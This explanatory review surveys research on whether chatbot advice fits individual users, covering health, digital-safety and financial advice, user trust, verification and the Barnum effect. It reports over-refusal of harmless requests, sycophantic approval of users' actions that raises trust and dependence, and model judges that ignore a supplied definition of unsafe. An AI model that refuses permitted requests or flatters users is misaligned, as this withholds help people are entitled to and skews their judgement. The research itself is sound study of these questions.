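Models sometimes have the decisive fact about a user and do not use it, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tested whether models use such facts with U-SafeBench, a collection of 157 user profiles and 1,507 requests. The profiles describe medical conditions or criminal records, and each request would be harmless from most people but risky from the person described. For example, someone with anorexia asks how long a person can go without eating, someone with alcohol use disorder asks for help buying beer, and someone with a conviction for arson asks how to start a fire quickly.

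The researchers gave each model the profile along with the request and counted a reply as safe only if the model refused. On average, the 18 models refused 18.6% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 63.8%, while GPT-4o refused 31.9%. These models are now at least two years old. In the version of the paper published in November 2025, In and colleagues tested 20 models and reached the same conclusion.

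The average makes chatbots look worse than they are, because it includes requests for an AI agent to act for the user, such as by buying a product. Models refused 43.1% of the risky questions but only 9.9% of the risky requests to agents. In and colleagues suggest that developers had paid less attention to the safety of agents.

Refusal is also a crude measure of safety. A reply that gave the person on insulin a fasting plan but told them to speak to their prescriber first could count as unsafe. The researchers also limited replies to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), so the model that classified them would not have received any warning that came later.

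A model that refuses more often also refuses people who could safely have had an answer. When In and colleagues paired 429 of the requests with a profile such as a healthy man with no criminal record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused 30.5% of them. If 140 of 1,000 people asking a question were at risk, close to the 14% in the fasting calculation, the model would refuse 89 of them at these rates. It would also refuse 262 of the other 860, or nearly three needless refusals for every useful one.

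The claim that one answer cannot suit every user is too strong if taken literally, because an answer like "See a doctor before you try this" is safe for almost everyone. But that answer is not much use to a healthy adult who wants to lose a little weight. It is harder to give an answer that protects vulnerable people and is still useful to everyone else.

In and colleagues found that they could ease this conflict by asking each model to list what it should avoid telling this particular user, and then to answer using the list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more of the risky requests (83.5%, up from 63.8%) and fewer of the harmless ones (25.4%, down from 30.5%). It seems to have already had the relevant knowledge without applying it. Most other models gained less, and the average for the 15 models that could follow the procedure rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

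### Real conversations about health

All these profiles were invented or assembled for a test, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used real ones. For the study, 1,252 people from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated all their ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Of 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated the replies on the seven-point scale from Kempermann and colleagues, and each conversation received the score of its worst reply. The researchers called a conversation high-risk if it scored 3 or less.

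About one in five health conversations was high-risk, with rates ranging from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. Most were much safer, with a median score of 6 in every country. The high-risk rate depended heavily on the subject, at 8–12% for general health information, 33–40% for questions about symptoms and 40–48% for questions about existing conditions and their care.

Rating each conversation by its worst reply makes long conversations look riskier. If 3% of replies were high-risk and they occurred at random, a conversation with two replies would have a 6% chance of containing a high-risk reply, while a conversation with ten would have a 26% chance.

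The one-in-five figure includes plain errors as well as answers that didn't suit the user. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of them. In one, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been near someone with the active disease, which contradicts medical guidelines and would have been bad advice whatever the family's circumstances.

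A second round of scoring came closer to measuring misfit. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers were able to use another model to gather lasting facts the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as illnesses, habits and family circumstances. The judge then scored these conversations again using those facts.

The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. Of the roughly 4,000 conversations that the judge had first rated low-risk, 25.8% (about 1,030) became high-risk. Only about 150 went from high-risk to low-risk. The proportion that became high-risk was almost the same in all four countries, between 25.2% and 26.3%.

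Ratings of fitness and lifestyle advice changed most. Depending on the country, the judge rated 28–38% of these conversations high-risk before seeing the user's history and 55–68% afterwards. One user in India asked about toning muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises that work several muscles at once. Without the user's history, the judge gave the advice 6 out of 7 and noted only a small risk of injury from poor form. After seeing that the user had once had surgery on the small intestine, the judge lowered the score to 1, because heavy lifting could cause a hernia or internal tearing.

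Questions about symptoms and existing conditions rose much less, by 6 to 16 percentage points, perhaps because a careless reply to them looks dangerous for any user. A developer who relied on context-blind scores would probably give fitness advice little attention, even though the user's history matters most there. The scores also hid a difference by age. After adjustment for the subject and the first score, the odds that a conversation would become high-risk were 1.46 times as high for users aged 36 and over as for those aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to older users disclosing more illnesses and medicines.

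### Whether the user's history explains the change

The judge's instructions again allowed it to take a point off for vulnerable users. To check whether this rule explained the drop, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella looked at the three ratings behind the overall score, because the rule did not apply to those ratings. When the judge could see the user's history, it rated harm as more likely (by 0.55 to 0.73 points, depending on the country) and more severe (by 0.32 to 0.39), and the safeguards as weaker (by 0.39 to 0.49). The rule alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

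The scores may also have fallen because the instructions told the judge to go through the user's health, family, finances and other circumstances in turn and look for added risks. After such a review, almost any advice might seem more dangerous. The researchers could have tested this by giving the judge a different user's history. If the scores had fallen just as far, the fit between the advice and the person would not have been the cause.

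Research on model judges eases this concern somewhat but raises another. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges on prompts containing recent slang and events. Explaining the unfamiliar terms improved the judges' verdicts, while irrelevant explanations hardly affected them. But when the researchers changed the definition of unsafe, the judges largely kept applying their own. If judges also keep to their own definitions when given a user's personal history, which the study did not test, a judge that rates lifting weights as healthy might miss a reason why one user should avoid it. The true share of hidden risk would then be higher than a quarter.

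The people in the study were not typical of their countries. They were crowdworkers who agreed to share their chats for payment, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men. The judge rescored conversations from only 427 people, and almost half of those conversations came from 107 users in Brazil. These conversations were also riskier than average before the judge saw any history, so it would be wrong to apply the one-in-four figure to all health conversations.

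The scores are also estimates of danger rather than records of injury. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not find out whether the user in India lifted the weights or what happened afterwards. A low score also does not always mean that ChatGPT ignored something it knew. It had no memory of earlier conversations when it launched in 2022, so in some cases it could not have known about an illness the user had mentioned weeks before. The advice still did not fit the user, but a better answer would have had to allow for a fact the model did not have.

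### Later versions of ChatGPT

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT using the context-blind scores for 14,420 conversations, each of which had replies from only one version. The table shows the percentage of conversations that were high-risk.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
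| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar rates, between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1. The smaller GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-5 in every country. The figures for GPT-5.2, the newest version in the data, are the least certain because they come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

A change in users or subjects does not seem to fully explain the rise up to GPT-5.1. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for subject and country. Among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, the high-risk share was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

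Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less often, keep people talking longer, or put helpfulness ahead of referring them to a doctor. Longer conversations could raise the rate even if individual replies were no worse, because each conversation takes the score of its worst reply. People may also have brought harder problems to ChatGPT as they came to rely on it. The researchers claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT changed. Their data end in February 2026, so the pattern may not hold for models released since.

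### Advice on digital safety

Human experts had a larger part in a test of advice about digital privacy, safety and security. In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) adapted 450 questions from Reddit and wrote a marking scheme for each. A model then used the schemes to mark 40,500 answers from 18 models. On a sample that the experts had also marked, the model's scores and theirs had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect.

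The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 87%. But 14% of answers scored below 65%, and every model averaged below that level on 7% of the questions. Such scores overstate how useful the answers are, because an answer earns points for avoiding false statements as well as for making useful ones. The scoring scheme for a question about the privacy software Tor offers 13 points for correct statements and 8 for avoiding wrong ones. An answer that made none of these statements would still earn 8 of the 21 points, or 38%.

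HelpBench does not score one answer for several users, so it cannot directly measure how poorly an answer suits different people. Still, some of the poor answers did not suit the user who asked. One model told a person who suspected malware on a device to get rid of the device, which is expensive advice for anyone who cannot easily replace it. Other answers failed to use a fact in the question. One user had lost access to an account on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and mentioned creating four new accounts in half an hour. The experts wanted the answer to explain that opening several accounts is a common warning sign for a site's security system, but most answers left this out.

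Meiklejohn and colleagues found the most serious failures in advice for people at risk, such as victims of domestic abuse. When asked how to remove spyware, most models gave only technical instructions. Removing spyware quickly is sensible for most people, but if an abusive partner installed it, its sudden disappearance can provoke violence. A chatbot may have no way of knowing which kind of user is asking, but a single answer could suit nearly everyone if it included a sentence warning that removal could alert the person who installed the spyware.

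## The case that users trust chatbots too readily

A warning about insulin or spyware protects readers only if they consider whether it applies to them. Many researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, think chatbot users rarely do. They think people judge an answer by how well it reads, seldom check it, and trust it more when it agrees with them, so they can take a reply written for a typical person as personal advice. Most of the experiments behind this view tested whether people believe false answers. False answers are easier to study than answers that do not fit the user, because a researcher can identify a false answer without knowing anything about the participant.

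### Why advice is hard to judge

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. A driver who pays for a new clutch, for example, may never learn whether the old one would have lasted. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), a conceptual paper on chatbots as advisers, cites an analysis by Biermann and colleagues that treats advice from algorithms as a credence good. Users cannot judge the quality of the advice, so they rely on fluent language, a confident tone and a professional-looking screen.

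Users can find it just as hard to tell whether advice fits their situation. Someone on insulin who follows advice to skip meals and comes to no harm for a week may conclude that the advice was safe, when they were lucky.

People often prefer a chatbot's advice to a human's, and sometimes it may be better. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit and asked people experienced in giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, to compare replies without knowing who had written them. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments, and the gap grew when they considered long-term benefit. They also rated whether each reply suited the recipient's situation, but they knew only what was in the post, so a reply could seem well tailored and still be wrong for someone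 who hadn't mentioned an illness.

People can also rate a chatbot's answers highly without wanting to rely on it. Bertina and Shakeri describe a study by Howe and colleagues in which participants rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas above those of newspaper columnists, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human.

### Length and tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell when a model is right. They showed 301 people in the US a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice and covered academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which chatbots do not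 normally display.

The table compares the model's confidence with that of the 122 participants who saw its normal explanations. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
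| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, and their explanations conveyed little of it.

For the other 179 participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, participants scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

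Tone also strongly affected people's confidence. They were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the tone matched the model's own confidence. With these responses, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves.

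On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were right more often than they were. Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have overestimated it. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were so poor at identifying which answers were wrong.

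Relying on the model was fairly sensible. Participants chose the model's answer on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who know little about a subject can do worse by trusting themselves than by trusting a chatbot, even if the chatbot is often wrong.

### Who checks an answer

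In principle, users could make up for poor judgement by looking things up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and the researchers deliberately made three of the six answers wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!"

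Checking was mostly a matter of habit. 82 people visited at least one website other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked, so they were not singling out suspicious answers to check. One participant who used ChatGPT throughout the day wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it".

People who reported more trust in chatbots visited fewer outside sources. Yazan and colleagues conclude that trust discourages checking, but they measured trust after the task, so checking could also have lowered trust. Someone who had looked up the answers and found several wrong would have had good reason to report less trust.

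Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate either. The researchers think participants started from the chatbot's answer and accepted the first page that agreed with it. The questions made this likely, because the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

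The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the estimated odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. The estimate for correct answers was almost the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance, so Yazan and colleagues treat the effect as specific to wrong answers. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them. Warmth did not significantly change how many questions people got right.

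Trusting the chatbot too little also led to mistakes. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its correct ones.

This experiment probably overstates how much people check in daily life. Participants knew software was recording their visits, and they had a search button in front of them. Most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researching products with a chatbot tended to accept the first answer they received, even on difficult tasks. They also cite work by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, in which people with access to AI checked less and did worse than people without it.

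Users may also trust chatbots too readily on health questions. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, report that users seldom open the sources a chatbot links to, although earlier research found that people who do so make better decisions about when to rely on it. In their own experiment, they varied the warmth and formality of a chatbot that 57 people used to search for health information. They found signs that the chatbot's style can change how often people use the source pages, and that its effect on checking depends on how well a person understands health information.

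### Agreement and trust

People also trust a chatbot more when it takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

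In the live chats, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than people with the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the live experiment and one of the experiments using imagined scenarios, approval raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 6–8% and in its integrity by 6–9%. People also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

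These figures compare approval with criticism, so they do not show how much approval adds to trust in an ordinary answer. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap may come from people losing trust in a chatbot that condemned them. The researchers acknowledge they had no neutral reply for comparison, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

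If someone asks a chatbot whether to try fasting and receives a general plan with no objection, they may take the plan as a judgement that fasting is suitable for them, even if the chatbot didn't flatter them or approve of anything.

The live experiment also comes close to testing whether people accept answers that don't fit their situation. The researchers decided whether the chatbot would approve before any participant described a conflict, so the verdict could not depend on what the person had done. Participants nevertheless often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". But the chatbot could adapt its reasons to each story, and nobody established who had been at fault, so the experiment cannot show how many people accepted a verdict that was wrong for them.

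In an experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. Those told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its advice as worse, yet its approval swayed their judgement just as much. Making people warier of chatbots might therefore lower the trust they report in surveys without making them harder to influence. However, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more, so some beliefs about the source do matter.

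### The Barnum effect

People may also mistake a general text for a personal one, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. The classic demonstration is Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave a personality test to the 39 students in his introductory psychology class, and a week later handed each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "Security is one of your major goals in life."

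The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Thirty-four of them gave it 4 or 5, and the average was 4.3. They rated the test itself even more consistently, with only one score below 4.

When Forer asked the students to mark each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, they accepted an average of 10.2. Only 12 of the 39 agreed that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic". One student accepted just five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test 4. Forer concluded that once a description matches people to some minimum degree, they tend to accept all of it and then credit the method that produced it. He also thought overall judgements were more prone to this error than judgements of single statements.

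If chatbot answers work in the same way, the parts of a diet plan that suit nearly everyone could make the rest seem more credible. A reader who sees good advice about vegetables, sleep and water may also accept the eight-hour eating window, even if it doesn't suit them. Readers who judge each line separately might notice this, if they know what to look for.

The comparison is limited because Forer's students made a different mistake. Most of the statements were true of them, and their only error was to think the sketch was specific to them. A person on insulin who follows a general fasting plan wrongly assumes that the advice suits them. The students also had good reason to think the sketch was personal, since their teacher had told them he would base it on their test. Chatbot users have a weaker reason to think a reply is personal, because they typed in a question and the reply is addressed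 to "you".

There is little evidence on whether chatbots produce the Barnum effect. The nearest experiment is in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), whose participants read invented predictions about their behaviour as investors, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. People rated the predictions attributed to AI as valid, reliable, useful and personalised, and the researchers suggest the Barnum effect as one explanation.

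Participants who were more interested in the subject believed the predictions more. The estimates imply that the most interested participants rated the predictions about 1.1 points more valid on a seven-point scale than the least interested did. How analytically participants tended to think made no significant difference. If the pattern extends to advice, the people who care most about losing weight may be the most likely to think a general plan fits them. But the predictions were fictitious, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the label "AI" than about what chatbots write.

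*Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined fortune-telling by the Chinese model DeepSeek. Many users who posted about its readings on social media called them accurate, and some called them "scarily" accurate. The researchers attribute this largely to the Barnum effect and to people's tendency to notice what confirms their beliefs. They did not test that explanation, and they point out that people are more likely to post about striking successes than failures. No experiment seems to have tested whether users mistake a chatbot's ordinary general advice, such as a diet plan or a savings tip, for advice tailored to them.

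### From false answers to answers that do not fit

The experiments by Steyvers and Yazan used answers that were right or wrong for everyone, so they measured trust in wrong answers, not in correct answers that don't suit the reader. Their findings about style probably apply to both, because length, confidence and warmth can make a reply persuasive whether or not it suits the reader. A confident tone may even be more justified in an answer that doesn't suit the reader than in one that is wrong. For example, a model's high confidence that fasting helps people lose weight can be justified, but a tone that matches it would make the reply more persuasive to someone who should not fast.

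The findings on checking carry over less well, because users can check an answer's facts without noticing that it doesn't fit their situation. Searching "does intermittent fasting work?" will mostly confirm what the chatbot wrote. A person on insulin would have to add "with insulin" to the search, and anyone who thought to do that would already have seen the problem. The number of users who check their answers is therefore a poor guide to how many would discover that an answer doesn't fit them.

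The usual measure of overconfidence can also miss the problem. Researchers call people well calibrated if, for example, the answers they consider 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time. Suppose, as in the earlier fasting calculation, that a plan is wrong for about 14% of the people who ask, and that every one of them is 86% confident that it suits them. As a group they are well calibrated, even though the people the plan could harm are as confident as everyone else. To detect this failure, a study would have to compare the confidence of those two groups instead of averaging over all users.

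Users are more likely to know the facts they need to judge whether an answer fits them than the facts they need to check a trivia answer. For example, nearly everyone who injects insulin knows that they do, but few people know which country has the second-highest number of plant species. However, the experiments with "all ducks lay eggs" suggest that users may not think of the relevant facts about themselves while reading.

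A direct test would give the same sound advice to people it suits and people it doesn't, and ask each whether it applies to them. None of the experiments described here did this. It would also help to distinguish between two kinds of user who may both be accused of trusting chatbots too readily. Someone who knows that skipping meals on insulin is dangerous, but starts the fasting plan without thinking of it, has trusted the reply too much. Someone who never learned of the danger might doubt the reply, look up fasting, find that it works for most people, and start the plan anyway.

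## The case that the danger is overstated

Some researchers, economists and financial planners think people with these fears underestimate both users and general advice. They argue that many people are already suspicious of chatbots, and that the alternative is often a web search or no help at all. They also argue that many questions need only a general answer, and that a chatbot can be too careful. Few people make all of these arguments, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

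### Distrust of AI

If users discounted what chatbots told them, answers that did not fit their situation would do less damage. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested whether 1,502 US adults discounted such advice. They preregistered their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data in July 2025. Participants read conversations in which fictional patients asked about diet and cholesterol, chest discomfort, and egg freezing. The researchers told each participant, at random, that the advice came from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

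The table shows the average ratings. The first two columns cover the diet and chest conversations.

| Source | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the patient follow it? (1–4) | Competence of the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

Participants discounted advice from AI, but only slightly when judging whether the patient should follow it. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered at least as much as who gave it. Some participants saw advice that most people would expect, and others saw accurate but surprising advice. The second group rated the advice 0.34 points less credible, whatever the source.

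For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to seek emergency care. The surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, because details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. Participants were more doubtful of the advice that took the patient's details into account, and the gap grew to 0.48 points. Because general answers tend to sound like common sense, this kind of doubt offers little protection against them.

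Participants who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak and did not appear for ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues cite research linking this scepticism to having no regular doctor and putting off visits. If that link holds, some of the people least likely to check with a professional may be the least suspicious of a medical chatbot.

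The experiment may overstate how much people discount AI in daily life, because the researchers removed anyone who could not correctly name the source of the advice. Surveys of the whole public may also overstate how much users distrust chatbots. In a Harris Poll survey for NerdWallet, a personal finance company, 55% of Americans said they would not trust chatbots to give them good financial advice, but those people are presumably less likely to ask for it. Lower trust also does not necessarily mean less influence, as Cheng and colleagues found.

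Some users notice when an answer is generic. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, interviewed 24 people in Germany as they used ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, to decide what to do about a set of symptoms. Some complained about generic responses. Others trusted the system more when its advice seemed personal, which could mislead them if a chatbot makes a standard answer seem personal by repeating details from the question.

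### What people would use instead

Advice from leaflets, web pages and friends can also fail to fit the person who follows it. The writer of a magazine article about fasting, for example, does not know which readers inject insulin. A chatbot therefore adds to the danger only if it leaves people worse off than these other sources would.

Language models tend to do better than laypeople without help at self-triage, which means deciding whether and where to seek care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models were right in 57.8–76.0% of cases and unaided laypeople in 47.3–62.4%. The review advised against either recommending or discouraging these tools for everyone.

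But people do not always gain from a chatbot that outperforms them. After their interviews, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked 600 people to judge a real patient's symptoms before and after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada. Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share was almost unchanged, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. Participants saw only a finished reply, so they could not ask ChatGPT to explain or reconsider.

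In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did let users converse with the chatbots. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a cold to bleeding on the brain. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest, the control group, used any source they liked. Most of the control group used Google or another search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, neither of which was better than the control group's result. Bean and colleagues advise people to rely on online searches or their own judgement.

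These were old models by late 2026, and other comparisons with search are less discouraging. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), people who had both a chatbot and a search engine answered 61.4% of health questions correctly. Bink and colleagues had earlier found that people with only a search engine answered 65% correctly on the same tasks, but the gap is small enough that it could reflect differences between the participants. For questions about treating dementia, the review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found two studies in which language models did better than search engines but worse than clinical guidelines.

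Participants in the experiments by Kopka and Bean also had a description of the patient, whereas real users may leave out the decisive fact. The results therefore give only a rough idea of which source would more often lead someone on insulin to a dangerous plan.

The argument from access is strongest where professional help is scarce or expensive. Otis and colleagues (2026) tested it with small businesses in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave half of 640 entrepreneurs an assistant based on GPT-4 and the other half printed-style training guides from the International Labour Organization. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the assistant cost only a few dollars per person once built, whereas traditional programmes need far more time, labour and travel.

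On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of about 2.5%, which wouldn't show the harm to the first group.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Struggling owners more often followed generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can raise costs or reduce income without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to choose suggestions that fitted their business. This comes close to showing directly that generic advice did not fit the struggling owners' businesses, although it depends on a comparison of subgroups, and the gain for stronger owners is less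 certain. It also weakens the argument that cheap advice is better than none, since the struggling owners would have done better with the guides.

Holtz still thinks the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from helping the overwhelming majority, perhaps by adding human coaches.

### When general advice is enough

The case for general advice is strongest in personal finance, because many people neglect the basics. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people from age 22 until death. For each simulated year, they took a request from a respondent in a similar position, inserted the simulated person's current figures, and sent it to GPT-5.2. They assumed the person followed the advice exactly.

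A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial savings. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 in financial savings by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

This comparison favours the chatbot because it compares people following the chatbot's advice perfectly with the way people really behave. Anyone who followed a good budgeting leaflet exactly for 40 years might also do well. Choukhmane and colleagues say they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it.

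Some of the advice behind the average was also unsuitable. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by a similar percentage. That may be necessary for someone with no savings, but many of these people had enough saved to cover the gap. Adding their savings and other financial details to the request hardly changed the result. The cuts were smaller with a structured request that also asked for professional advice based on lifetime planning, but few ordinary users would think to write one.

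The wording of requests had other effects. Advice based on requests from people who had never used AI for financial guidance led to 5.7% less wealth at age 60 than advice based on requests from people who had. Wealth was 4.1% lower for people who got at least one question wrong on a test of financial knowledge than for those who got them all right, mainly because the model recommended fewer shares to them. The advice was not necessarily worse, since someone who dislikes risk may reasonably prefer fewer shares.

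Financial experts draw a similar line between basic and harder questions. Fortune's *Can AI replace financial advisors?* reports that chatbots can give good general advice on budgeting or improving a credit score, but that specific questions are more worrying. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), experts think chatbots work best for people with very basic questions and for skilled users who supply a lot of detail. People in between are more likely to get a wrong answer.

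Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, gave Michigan Public an example. She told a chatbot that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. It confidently recommended an S corporation, a type of company with some tax advantages. After she added more facts, it recommended a limited liability company instead. Harrison kept asking because she knew the subject, and a client without her training might have stopped at the first answer.

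A trial on the Google Health App suggests that a plain chatbot can also be good enough for some health tasks. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults, compared three chatbots that helped people prepare for a doctor's appointment. One had few special instructions, and the other two followed structured steps. Independent clinicians rated all three similarly high for medical safety and appropriateness, but the structured versions were better at covering what mattered and matching each patient's health context. However, these people were preparing to see a doctor, who could catch a mistake before they acted on it.

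Current models answer some health questions less well. In a test published in the journal *BMJ Open*, about 30% of chatbot responses lacked full context and another 19.6% were inaccurate or misleading, according to HealthDay. The questions included topics prone to misinformation, so the rates for everyday questions may be lower.

### What caution costs

Cautious advice can also be unsuitable for the person who receives it. In the financial simulation, more than 98% of the retirement withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were 4% of savings or less, in line with a rule many human advisers use. In the researchers' economic model, almost nobody withdrew so little. A retiree who followed the advice could live more frugally than necessary for decades, although that might suit someone who wants to leave money to their children.

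Chatbots that are cautious about health can send people to a doctor unnecessarily. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, was right in only 35.2% of non-urgent cases in a test and often suggested unnecessary care. Needless refusals, like those that In and colleagues counted, are another drawback of caution.

Warnings and exceptions also make answers longer and harder to read. Some of the people Kopka, Wang and colleagues interviewed felt overwhelmed by too much information. Every readability assessment in the dementia review put the chatbot's text above the recommended US sixth-grade level (usually age 11 or 12).

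Teaching people to distrust advice can make them ignore good advice, which researchers call under-reliance. Ada had correctly solved 19 of the 27 cases in the German experiment (about 70%), but people who had seen its advice were right only 64.5% of the time. If Ada did equally well in the experiment, at least one participant in 20 must have rejected correct advice. Some of the people who overruled the chatbot in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also rejected correct advice.

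Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much advice harms the people it doesn't suit. Suppose a fasting plan benefits 86% of the people who ask and harms the other 14%, as in the earlier calculation. If the only options were to give everyone the plan or refuse everyone, refusing would be better only if the average harm were more than about six times the average benefit (0.86 / 0.14). The harm might well be that large for a plan that helps most people lose a little weight but could cause a seizure in someone on insulin, though it probably would not be for a savings tip. A brief warning to people on insulin would avoid some of the harm without withholding the plan from everyone else.

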